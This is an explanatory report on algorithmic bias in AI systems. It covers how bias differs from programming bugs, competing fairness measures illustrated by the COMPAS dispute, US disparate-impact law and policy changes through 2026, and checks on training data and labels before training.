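# Detecting bias in AI systems and training engineers to recognise it

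## What bias in an AI system is and how it differs from a programming error

Algorithmic bias usually means that a computer system repeatedly gives one group of people worse decisions than another without a good reason. Employers, lenders, hospitals, universities and courts use computer systems to decide, or help decide, who gets an interview, a loan, a place on a care programme or release before trial. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, mention two of the best-known cases: face recognition that performs worse on people with feminine features or darker skin, and models of reoffending that rate people of colour as a higher risk than white people.

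Such a result can occur even if nobody intended it and the code contains no mistakes. This is possible because of where these systems get their rules.

### How a model gets its rules

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. A payroll program deducts 20% because a programmer typed 20%. In machine learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI, the programmer instead writes a procedure that works out the rules from examples.

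Suppose an employer wants a model that predicts which applicants will do well. It gathers the files of people it hired in the past to use as training data. Each file contains features, the information the model will receive as input, such as a test score, years of experience or degree subject. It also contains a label, the answer the model learns to predict, such as whether the person got a good or poor review after two years. Nobody can directly observe how good an employee is, so the employer uses the review as a proxy, a measurable substitute.

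Training then starts with a rule whose numbers are more or less arbitrary, for example one weight for each feature. The training procedure applies the rule to the examples, compares the predictions with the labels, and summarises the disagreement as a single quantity, the objective, such as the number of wrong predictions. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the objective and repeats these steps until further changes no longer reduce it. The finished set of weights is the model, which the employer applies to new applicants, for whom there is no label yet. A language model of the kind behind a chatbot is first trained in the same way, with text as the data and the next word as the label.

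Fazelpour and Danks distinguish between the learning algorithm, the dataset and the resulting model, and point out that arguments about algorithmic bias are in practice almost always about the model. The model's rule was learned from the examples and the objective, not written by a programmer. If managers used to give women worse reviews for the same work, the labels contain that pattern, and training doesn't separate it from a pattern that reflects ability, since learning either one lowers the error count. The error count includes nothing about groups of people unless someone adds it.

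### What the word "bias" means

People in this field use "bias" in several senses, often without distinguishing them. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, start from the most neutral sense, which is deviation from a standard. The same thing can therefore be biased by one standard and unobjectionable by another. Their example is the American labour market, where women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from women's share of the population, so both are statistical biases. Deciding whether either is also a moral bias requires a view of what the distribution ought to be and facts about how it came about.

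Statistical bias in a model is a systematic gap between its estimates and the true values. If engineers train a self-driving car only on the streets of Pittsburgh, its model may fit Pittsburgh perfectly but be systematically wrong for the country as a whole, even though nobody has discriminated against anyone. Moral bias is a departure from a moral norm, such as when a prediction about a student depends illegitimately on the student's gender.

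Bias in the legal sense is a departure from the law. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, describe the two forms that courts recognise. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group. Disparate impact means applying the same rule to everyone when it burdens one group more than others. The law concerns protected groups, whose members share a characteristic, such as sex, race, age or disability, that law or policy shields from discrimination.

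Emory and Grossman also list neutral senses of the word "bias". An autocorrect function has a bias towards "the" over "teh" and would be useless without it. In a neural network, biases are adjustable numbers, as weights are, so an engineer who reports changing a model's biases may not be talking about fairness.

The statistical and moral standards can conflict. Danks and London imagine a model for allocating health care in a population whose current state is unjust. Its developers might deliberately train it on data that show the distribution they want instead of the one that exists, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. The reverse case gets more attention. Fazelpour and Danks describe a university where racism holds minority students back. A model trained on the university's records will predict that these students are less likely to succeed, and measured against those records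 the prediction is correct. The model accurately reproduces an unfair situation, which is a reason to doubt Emory and Grossman's claim that all discriminatory bias is "necessarily statistical bias".

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 paper *Bias in Computer Systems* gives the most useful definition for this report. It defines a computer system as biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. A systematic error that treats nobody unfairly doesn't count, and neither does an unfair decision that never recurs. (The International Organization for Standardization defines bias more loosely, as any systematic difference in treatment, whether or not it is unfair.) From here on, "bias" without an adjective means systematically disadvantaging a group of people in a way that is unjustified under a moral or legal standard.

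### A correct program with a biased result

In an invented example, an employer gives the same test to 1,000 applicants, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. Applicants in A would succeed in the job if they score 60 or more, and fail if they score less. In B the threshold is 50, because the test understates what people in B can do. A tenth of each group scores between 50 and 59. The 90 applicants in A with these scores would all fail in the job, while the 10 in B would all succeed.

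The employer wants a single cutoff for everybody. Assume that it has complete records, including how each person would turn out, and that a programmer writes a program to find the best cutoff from them. The program tries every cutoff from 0 to 100. For each one it counts the people whom the cutoff would accept although they would fail, adds the people whom it would refuse although they would succeed, and keeps the cutoff with the smallest total. If scores within the band from 50 to 59 are evenly spread, the counts come out like this:

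| | Cutoff 50 | Cutoff 55 | Cutoff 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in A (900 people) | 90 | 45 | 0 |
| Errors in B (100 people) | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Total if B also had 900 people | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Raising the cutoff by one point prevents nine errors in A and adds one in B, so the search selects a cutoff of 60. A higher cutoff would start to exclude people in A who would succeed. At 60, the program judges 990 of 1,000 people correctly, an accuracy of 99%. All ten errors are refusals of qualified people in B. If B has 40 qualified people, the program refuses a quarter of them, while it refuses no qualified person in A.

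Anyone who checks the program step by step will find no bug. It counts the errors and compares the totals correctly, and 60 is the cutoff with the fewest errors. It never uses an applicant's group. A second programmer with the same brief would write an equivalent program and also get 60.

With the original numbers, the cutoff works against B because B is small. If B had 900 members instead of 100, the tenth of B that scores between 50 and 59 would grow from 10 people to 90, and cutoffs of 50 and 60 would produce 90 errors each. The program's choice between them would then depend on whether it counts up from 0 or down from 100, a detail hardly any programmer would think about. The code is the same in both situations, and the test is equally unfair.

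The employer could change the objective. To make 50 the best choice with 900 people in A and 100 in B, it would have to count a wrongful refusal as more than nine times as bad as a wrongful acceptance. That figure is a judgement about what the employer owes to whom, so it can't be found in the data or by debugging.

*Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025) shows how statistical biases can lead to morally significant bias, in response to the claim sometimes made that algorithms themselves cannot be biased. The cutoff program is a small example. Its bias comes partly from the test scores and partly from the decision to give every error equal weight.

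### The same program with a bug in it

The program could also contain an ordinary bug. Suppose the brief is to accept everyone with 60 or more, but the programmer types "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to". The program then refuses everyone with exactly 60.

This slip is a departure from the specification, the statement of what the program is supposed to do. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 100 papers, uses the standard definition of a bug as an imperfection in a program that makes its actual behaviour differ from the required behaviour. The refusal of ten qualified people in B does not conflict with anything in the brief, since the employer asked for the fewest errors and got them. The refusals depart from a norm about how to treat people, which in this case nobody had written down.

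The slip is a single missing symbol that can be located in the code, whereas the bias has no single location because it depends on the test, the objective and who applies. Fazelpour and Danks hold that bias is never a matter of the code or the mathematics alone, and that the same student-support algorithm could be unbiased at one university and biased at another. A model can even disadvantage a group in one use and favour it in another. Suppose a model predicts success from first-year grades, and minority students face extra difficulties in their first year. A university that uses those predictions to allocate places or financial aid puts minority students at a disadvantage. If it uses the same code to decide who gets extra support, they may have an advantage.

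Anyone patient enough can find a programming error by reading the code, but reading the code may not reveal bias. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why with a hiring program. Its decision function takes two inputs, the rank of the applicant's college (a lower number is better) and years of experience. It hires anyone whose college ranks 5 or better, and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank is more than −5. Ethnicity appears nowhere in the function, but it affects which college people attend, and in the simulated population members of one ethnic group have 5 added to their college rank.

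An applicant from outside that group with 12 years of experience and a college ranked 15 has a difference of −3, and the program hires them. If the same applicant were in the group, the college rank would become 20 and the difference −8, and the program would reject them. Among 30,000 simulated applicants, Akash and colleagues found 2,250 whose decision flipped when they changed the ethnicity. A person wrote this program in a dozen lines, whereas the rule inside a large neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers, and reading them reveals little.

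A single case is also enough to prove the programming error, such as an applicant who scored 60 and was refused. If an applicant from group B scored 55 and was refused but would have succeeded, that is an error too. But every imperfect predictor makes errors, and this case alone can't show whether they are concentrated in group B. Akash and colleagues argue that no single input can violate fairness between individuals, because this kind of unfairness is a relation between a person and a similar person from another group. Chen and colleagues conclude that a fairness test needs a pair of inputs, or a whole set of people from different groups, whereas an ordinary test can judge one output from one input.

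Even comparing a pair of files can miss bias. If an engineer changes B to A on the file of the applicant from B who scored 55 and leaves everything else alone, the program refuses again and the comparison finds nothing. A difference appears only if the engineer also raises the score from 55 to 65 to undo the effect of belonging to B, just as Akash and colleagues adjust the college rank along with the ethnicity. The engineer can do this only by already knowing that the test score understates B by ten points.

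Finally, the two differ in how they are repaired. Correcting the slip takes one keystroke, and the program then does what the brief requires. For bias, *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) groups the available methods by whether they act on the data before training, the learning algorithm during training, or the predictions after training. In the cutoff example, the employer could find a better test, raise the penalty for a wrongful refusal, or use a cutoff of 60 for A and 50 for B. Using two cutoffs would remove every error, but it would also treat people differently because of their group, which brings in the law on disparate treatment.

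A fix added after a model is trained may leave the cause of its bias in place. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI responded when its image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". The company silently added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but did not change the model. Google's photo app had misclassified Black users as apes, and after years of failed fixes the company turned off primate recognition altogether.

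Such patches can help. Akash and colleagues extracted rules that describe where their hiring program discriminates, and used them to block or relabel decisions there. This cut the number of flipped decisions from 2,250 to 2 and left the original program in place. A cruder fix, replacing the program with a decision tree, raised the number to 2,430.

### Three places where bias comes from

Bias can originate outside the code, so engineers need to know where else to look. Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 paper classifies bias by its origin.

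Pre-existing bias exists before the system does. It comes from institutions, common attitudes, or the people who commission and design the software, as with the university whose racism shows up in its student records. Technical bias arises from the limits of the tools or from trying to make something human computable. Friedman and Nissenbaum give the example of a database that matches organ donors with patients and lists the candidates screen by screen, which gives those on the first screen an advantage over those on the third. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or circumstances differ from those the designers had in mind. Danks and London mention a health-care algorithm that is moved from a research hospital to a rural clinic. If the algorithm treats the clinic as having the hospital's resources, it will allocate care badly there, although it may have worked well at the hospital.

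The cutoff program can illustrate all three kinds of bias with little change. The test underrates applicants from B, which is a pre-existing bias that enters the program through the scores. The objective counts every error equally, so the larger group has more influence on the cutoff than the smaller one, which is a technical bias. Emergent bias would arise if the employer had found its cutoff in a town where every applicant belonged to A, and people from B moved there some years later. A cutoff of 60 makes no errors among the original applicants and harms nobody, but when people from B begin to apply, the unchanged program rejects qualified applicants. Comparing groups before release would not have revealed the problem, because there was only one group.

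### How well the contrast holds up

Ordinary software often lacks a sound specification, although the comparison so far has assumed that it has one. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, writes in a column for Communications of the ACM that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. She has looked at hundreds of such accidents in nearly 40 years, and by her account none came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software, for example, was safe on that rocket, but reusing it on the Ariane 5 led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite. Emergent bias arises in much the same way, when a system that suited one setting is used in another.

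Leveson's evidence comes from her own casework on physical accidents, not discrimination. But if she is even roughly right, software usually does harm by correctly following a bad specification, so this does not distinguish biased AI from other harmful software.

Bias can also come from a programming error. The Markup (2020) reported on a tool in Arkansas that calculated hours of care from a survey about people's abilities and health problems. Many people's hours dropped drastically, and Legal Aid of Arkansas sued. During the lawsuit, advocates discovered that the vendor had inadvertently failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. This was a programming error, and it affected people with particular disabilities. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) also lists implementation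 errors among the causes of bias, alongside automated learning from data and behaviour that emerges from the system as a whole.

One branch of software engineering treats bias as a defect. Chen and colleagues define a "fairness bug" as any imperfection in a system that makes its behaviour conflict with the required fairness conditions. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) similarly argues that a model's bias reflects human discrimination from an ethical perspective and is a defect from the perspective of software quality. *FairLint-DL* (2026) presents an extension for a popular code editor that checks a dataset for bias before a model is trained on it, on the reasoning that bias costs less to fix early. *Fairness Testing* (2017) introduced Themis, a tool that generates tests for discrimination, and found that discrimination was common even in software whose designers had made fairness an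 explicit goal.

Engineers' description of bias as a bug is useful, since these tools do find problems, but it leaves developers with the harder task of deciding what counts as fair. A fairness bug is a departure from a required condition, and that condition, as Chen and colleagues say, depends on which definition of fairness the developers adopt. There are several definitions, and some of them cannot all hold at once. An employer who requires that equal shares of A and B get the job will get a different list of bugs from one who requires that qualified people have the same chance in both groups. The second list will have the cutoff program near the top, since it accepts every qualified person in A but only three-quarters of those in B. A test cannot find a fairness bug until the employer has chosen a definition. From interviews with 22 practitioners, de Souza Santos and colleagues concluded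 that people who build these systems find the definitions difficult to interpret and apply.

The same fault can be both a bug and a bias. A bug is a kind of cause, a departure from what somebody specified, while bias is a kind of effect and concerns who bears the harm. The error in Arkansas was both. The cutoff of 60 was a bias but not a bug, since it worked as specified. The mistyped comparison was a bug, and it was also a bias only if one group has more people who score exactly 60.

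The distinction between bias and a programming error matters mostly for how engineers test a system. A program can pass a code review and every test against its specification and still be biased, because neither check compares groups. Before engineers can test for fair treatment, someone has to decide what it requires in the case at hand and write it down.

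## Deciding what counts as bias in a given system

To write down what fair treatment requires, a team has to choose which decision to examine, which groups to compare, which harm to look for and how to measure it.

### Choices that come before the test

Many AI systems only inform a human decision, so there may be both an output and a decision to check for bias. For example, a model gives a defendant a risk score, and a judge reads it before setting bail. In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand fairness*, Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders ask whether an auditor can approve a system on its outputs alone when people may have altered the results afterwards. Comparing the scores tests only the model, so an auditor also has to compare bail decisions to see what happened to defendants.

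How a score is used also determines what counts as harm. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that a high risk score can lead to a stricter penalty in some courts, whereas the federal courts use a similar score to decide who gets support after conviction. A mistaken "high risk" score therefore harms a defendant at sentencing but may bring extra help later. Chouldechova also mentions estimates that missing a future offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging somebody, though the person wrongly flagged might weigh the two errors differently.

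An audit can't find bias against a group it leaves out of the comparison. Chouldechova's data covered six racial groups, but she analysed only the two largest, black and white defendants, who made up 85% of the people in the data. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same data to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else, on the grounds that a tool developed mainly on white people may work less well for minorities.

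Data scientists usually choose which groups to compare and how to measure bias. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count more than fifty proposed measures and call choosing among them a value judgement. They argue that in hiring, recruiters and job seekers are better placed than data scientists to make that judgement, but usually lack the technical background to interpret the options.

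### Four measures

Most of the fifty are variations on a few ideas. In the formulas below, D = 1 means the system gives a positive decision, and Y = 1 means the person really is a positive case, such as someone who would succeed in the job. A and B are the groups, and P is probability.

| Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | P(D=1 given A) = P(D=1 given B) |
| Equal error rates | P(D=1 given Y=0, A) = P(D=1 given Y=0, B), and P(D=0 given Y=1, A) = P(D=0 given Y=1, B) |
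| Equal precision | P(Y=1 given D=1, A) = P(Y=1 given D=1, B) |
| Counterfactual fairness | For each person, P(D=1 had they belonged to A) = P(D=1 had they belonged to B) |

The employer with the cutoff of 60 shows how far they can differ. Suppose 30% of each group scores 60 or more. The employer then hires 270 of the 900 applicants in A and 30 of the 100 in B, and all 300 succeed. It also rejects the ten qualified people in B who scored below 60.

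The employer passes the test of **equal selection rates**, because it selects 30% of each group. This measure protects access to jobs, loans or places. It doesn't need a label, so it is useful when the records of who did well are suspect. But it misses the ten refusals, because it doesn't account for 40% of B being qualified, compared with only 30% of A.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe a company with such a bad reputation among women that only very strong female candidates apply. If it accepts men and women at the same rate, it holds women to a higher standard, but comparing acceptance rates does not reveal this. They also object that an employer passes by hiring 50 of 100 men and 1 of 2 women. The comparison can also wrongly indicate bias, since a lender may approve fewer people in one group because they have less money. Comparing only applicants of similar means avoids this error,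 provided the difference in means is an acceptable reason for the lower approval rate. Auditors often express the comparison as an impact ratio and look more closely when it falls below 0.8.

**Equal error rates.** The employer fails this test because its false negative rate is zero in A and 25% in B, although its false positive rate is zero in both. The measure protects people who deserve a favourable decision from being denied it more often because of their group. But applying it requires knowing who deserved a favourable decision, so unfair labels can hide a model's errors. The employer could also equalise the rates by turning away a quarter of the qualified people in A, which would help nobody in B.

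**Equal precision** requires the share of positive predictions that are right, called precision or positive predictive value (PPV), to be the same in each group. It is 100% in both groups, so the employer passes again. A positive decision then means the same thing whoever receives it. The corresponding requirement for scores is calibration, which means that among people with a score of 7, for example, the same share in each group should turn out to be positive cases. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) explains that anyone who uses a score without this property has an incentive to read it differently for different groups. The weakness of equal precision is that it ignores everyone the system turned down.

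**Counterfactual fairness**, as Verheyden and colleagues describe it, concerns whether the recommendation for a single candidate would change if, say, a woman were a man. It protects individuals, who can be overlooked when results are averaged. The cutoff program passes if an engineer changes only the group on the file, but fails if the engineer also corrects the score. The full measure requires such corrections, so the engineer needs a theory of how belonging to a group affected everything else in the file. People can reasonably disagree about that theory, and if it is wrong, the result will be too.

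### Why the measures conflict

It would be convenient to demand all of these at once. Usually that is impossible, for reasons of arithmetic that better engineering can't remove.

Let p be the share of true positives in a group, also known as its base rate, and let FPR and FNR be its false positive and false negative rates. In a group of N people there are pN true positives, of whom the system finds pN × (1−FNR). For each correct positive prediction it makes (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong ones by the (1−p)N true negatives gives Chouldechova's identity:

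FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but p differs, FPR has to differ as well, unless the system makes no false positives or finds no true positives at all. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both:

| | Group with p = 0.5 | Group with p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
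| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| True negatives | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but an innocent person in the group on the left is four times as likely to be flagged as one in the group on the right. The selection rates also differ, with 50% flagged on the left and 20% on the right.

Each way of closing the gap has a drawback. Raising the false positive rate on the right to 0.20 means wrongly flagging 160 people there, which reduces precision to 50%, compared with 80% on the left. Lowering the rate on the left to 0.05 while keeping precision at 80% means finding only 100 of the 500 actual positives.

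Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They required scores to be calibrated within each group and to have the same average in both groups, both for people who are actually positive and for people who are actually negative. A method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can nearly meet them only if one of those situations nearly holds. The proof applies to any way of assigning scores, so replacing the algorithm with a panel of human experts wouldn't remove the conflict.

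### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, a product of the company Northpointe, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In May 2016, *Machine Bias*, by the news organisation ProPublica, compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with whether defendants reoffended over the following two years. It reported that COMPAS labelled 44.9% of the black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, against 23.5% of the white ones. Among those who did reoffend, COMPAS labelled 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk. ProPublica was therefore judging bias by whether error rates were equal for the two groups, and COMPAS did badly on that measure.

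Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias, relying on equal precision. ProPublica's own numbers support the company on that point. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reported that predictions of reoffending were right for 63% of black defendants and 59% of white ones. Academic critics added that COMPAS was well calibrated, and Chouldechova confirmed that it approximately was.

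Chouldechova also explained how both sides could be right. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When base rates differ this much, a tool that is equally precise for both groups must have unequal error rates. Some critics had objected to ProPublica counting everyone who scored above 4 as high risk and suggested a cutoff of 7, but Chouldechova found a large imbalance at that cutoff too.

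The arithmetic is only a partial defence of COMPAS, because it doesn't determine the size of the gap in false positive rates. Putting the reported figures into the identity gives rates of about 44% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants, close to what ProPublica found. If COMPAS had missed black reoffenders as often as it missed white ones, with the same precision, the rate for black defendants would have been about 32%. Different base rates account for some of the gap, and the rest comes from COMPAS flagging a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

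Chouldechova then worked out how such a gap affects sentences. Suppose everyone marked high risk gets the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who will not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the range of penalties. If the range is 12 months, ProPublica's figures imply that black defendants who will not reoffend serve, on average, about two and a half months more than white defendants who will not reoffend.

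Both sides also treated a new arrest as proof of reoffending. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the 51% figure is too high, and neither error rates nor precision will reveal this because both are calculated by counting arrests as reoffending.

No theorem can determine which side had the better measure. For a decision that keeps people in jail, the false positive rate measures the harm more directly, and ProPublica was right to publish it. Northpointe's measure matters to a judge who needs to know what a score of 8 means. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded more broadly that almost any way of assigning risk scores can reasonably be called biased under some definition.

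### Leaving the protected characteristic out

Developers can try to avoid the whole problem by removing race, sex and similar attributes from a model's features, an approach known as fairness through unawareness. There are good reasons to do this. A model that never receives a person's race can't give it a weight, the rule is easy to check, and the company can truthfully tell applicants that it applied the same formula to everyone. The company also avoids the most obvious form of disparate treatment.

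Other features carry the same information as the gender column. Galdon Clavell and colleagues imagine recruiters who judge candidates partly by their clothes, in a way that favours women, and never record what anyone wore. A model trained on those decisions has no feature for clothing, but if the files contain proxies for gender, it will learn to use them instead because they help predict whom the recruiters chose. Deleting the gender column has no effect on this. An engineer could delete the proxies as well, but many, such as postcode, college or work history, also contain information the employer legitimately wants.

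Leaving group membership out of a system can even cause the bias. The cutoff program, for example, can't correct for the test's unfairness to B without data on who is in B. The risk scores in the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues didn't use group membership either, and the measures still conflicted.

Checking for bias also requires the information that unawareness removes. Every formula in the table of measures refers to groups A and B, so a company that doesn't know who belongs to which group can't calculate any of them. Galdon Clavell and colleagues assume that companies seldom collect protected characteristics once a system is in use. The sensible compromise is to keep the characteristic in a separate file that testers can read but the model can't.

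Regulators need such records too. Since 1966, large American companies have had to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers by job category to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which used the figures to look for signs of discrimination. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing this report and five related ones. NPR reported in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) that the commission's members voted 2–1 in December to end the requirement for companies. This has only a limited effect on testing AI, because the reports covered employees, not the applicants a screening model had rejected.

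### Are unequal outcomes bias if the treatment was equal?

People who agree on the numbers may still disagree about whether a neutral rule with unequal results is biased. In American law this is the question of disparate impact, and the leading case is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The power company required a high-school education or a pass in an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded black workers. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company. It held that Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 on employment, applies to the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

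Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an alternative that is equally effective and has less impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

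Supporters of disparate-impact liability argue that it removes pointless barriers. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability* lists AI résumé reviews, unnecessary degree requirements and credit checks among the screens that reject people for reasons unrelated to the work. The argument is particularly strong for AI because a model has no motives and its developers may not have intended to discriminate, so a law that covers only intentional discrimination will often not apply.

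The most detailed case against disparate-impact liability is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The office argues that the Constitution promises equal treatment, not equal results. It also argues that because nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, employers who fear lawsuits will choose people by race to even out the numbers. Its example is New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters did best.

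The New Haven case supports both sides. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself unlawful because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. So the law already punished the overreaction. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the threat of liability still created a bad incentive, since the city overreacted even though it wasn't liable.

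That objection is serious against some remedies but much weaker against measuring outcomes. An employer that compares A and B and finds that its test is inaccurate for people in B can buy a more accurate test for everyone. Its reason matters, because the Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance. An unequal outcome is best treated as grounds for investigation. It becomes evidence of bias when nobody can give a good reason for it, or when another method would work as well with less harm.

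### The US government's position since 2025

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the doctrine. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which directed all agencies to give enforcement low priority. The order describes disparate-impact liability as a near-insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. That overstates the test, which gives the employer a defence and requires the worker to identify a specific practice. In September 2025 the EEOC told its investigators to close every pending charge based on disparate impact, as the law firm Dorsey reports in *Disparate Impact Liability* (2025).

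Agencies then began removing disparate impact from their rules. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed it from its regulations for recipients of federal money. The Transportation and Labor departments did the same in June and July 2026, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026), and the health department followed on 24 July. A lending rule that excludes disparate impact took effect on 21 July. Fair-housing groups and two companies are challenging the lending rule in court, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027.

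For hiring, the main document is the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026, which found the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. The opinion would allow liability only where a practice suggests a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and would treat aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. The OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since dropped the guidelines from its hiring regulations.

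None of this repeals Title VII. The opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a statute, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green points out in *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Workers can still sue under the 1991 text and, HR Law Watch notes, under state and local laws. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict rules for lenders.

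The June opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Federal advice has been inconsistent. *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule*, by the law firm Pillsbury, cites July 2025 guidance in which the Attorney General recommended that recipients of federal money evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. Doing so requires comparing outcomes between groups.

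## Checking the data and the objective before training

Engineers can find many causes of bias before they train a model. They need the training data, an account of how it was collected, the objective, and a separate file with each person's protected characteristics. It makes sense to check who is in the data and how the labels were produced before checking the features and the objective, because a feature that reveals someone's group does far more damage when the labels are wrong.

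### Who is in the sample and who is missing

The simplest check compares each group's share of the training data with its share of the people the system will assess. Engineers should also count missing values separately for each group, since a feature that is blank for half of one group provides little information about that group's members. *FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses a language model to do this automatically. The tool also suggests which columns are sensitive, and the user can overrule it.

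People missing from the records are harder to notice. An employer has performance reviews only for applicants it hired, so its files don't show how the rejected ones would have done. Hospital records leave out people who don't go to hospital. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) simulates such gaps using ten characteristics, drawn from earlier research, that may affect who ends up in the records, including income, stable housing, health insurance and age.

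Collecting more data from an underrepresented group is the obvious fix, and it sometimes works. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) used a small sample of chest X-rays to decide whose images to add. This reduced the difference in performance between groups by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the medical finding. Their method leads to balanced collection when a group is only scarce, but to collection from that group alone when its members are also more varied.

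But a group's absence from the training data often matters less than one would expect. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed some or all members of a disadvantaged group from the training data but not the test data, then measured the gap between that group's false negative rate and the other group's. Removing the whole group widened the gap significantly in only two of eight combinations of dataset and protected characteristic. In census data on who earns more than $50,000, it grew from 8 to 21 percentage points when the training data contained no women. In the other six combinations, it barely changed or shrank.

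A likely explanation is that a rule learned from one group works for another if the same features predict the same outcomes in both. When they don't, more data may not help either. Enlarging group B didn't help in the example of the employer with the cutoff, because the test was unfair. Ceccon and colleagues recommend using scarce data from small groups first for testing, but warn against using their result as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

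### How the labels were made

For each label, engineers should find out who assigned it, what that person knew, and whether the same standard applied to every group. Labels are often less reliable than they look. Arrest records depend on where the police patrol. Diagnoses depend partly on clinicians' judgement and resources, according to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*. In a widely used collection of chest X-rays, software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so an error by either the radiologist or the software can make a label wrong.

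A label is biased if people with the same condition or conduct get different labels depending on their group. Ceccon and colleagues deliberately introduced this bias by changing favourable labels to unfavourable ones in the disadvantaged group. When they mislabelled a fifth of the high-earning women in the census data, the gap in false negative rates rose from 8 to 21 percentage points. It rose by as much when they removed every woman.

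They also found that once a fifth of these labels were wrong, leaving the group out of training gave a smaller gap in six of the eight combinations. Only one of the six differences was larger than its standard deviation across repeated runs, so this is weak evidence for leaving anyone out, though it is a good reason to check the labels before adding more people.

Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the fault because engineers usually set aside part of the same data for the test. The test labels are then wrong in the same way, and a model that reproduces them scores well. Engineers can check the labels by asking several people to relabel a sample without knowing anyone's group, or by finding a second label from a different source and seeing whether the two disagree more often for one group. If they do, the engineers have to correct the labels or choose others.

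Amazon's abandoned CV-screening tool is a well-known case of a model trained on the record of past choices. Dastin (2018) reports in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that a team in Edinburgh worked on programs that gave job candidates one to five stars. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The training data were CVs submitted to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men.

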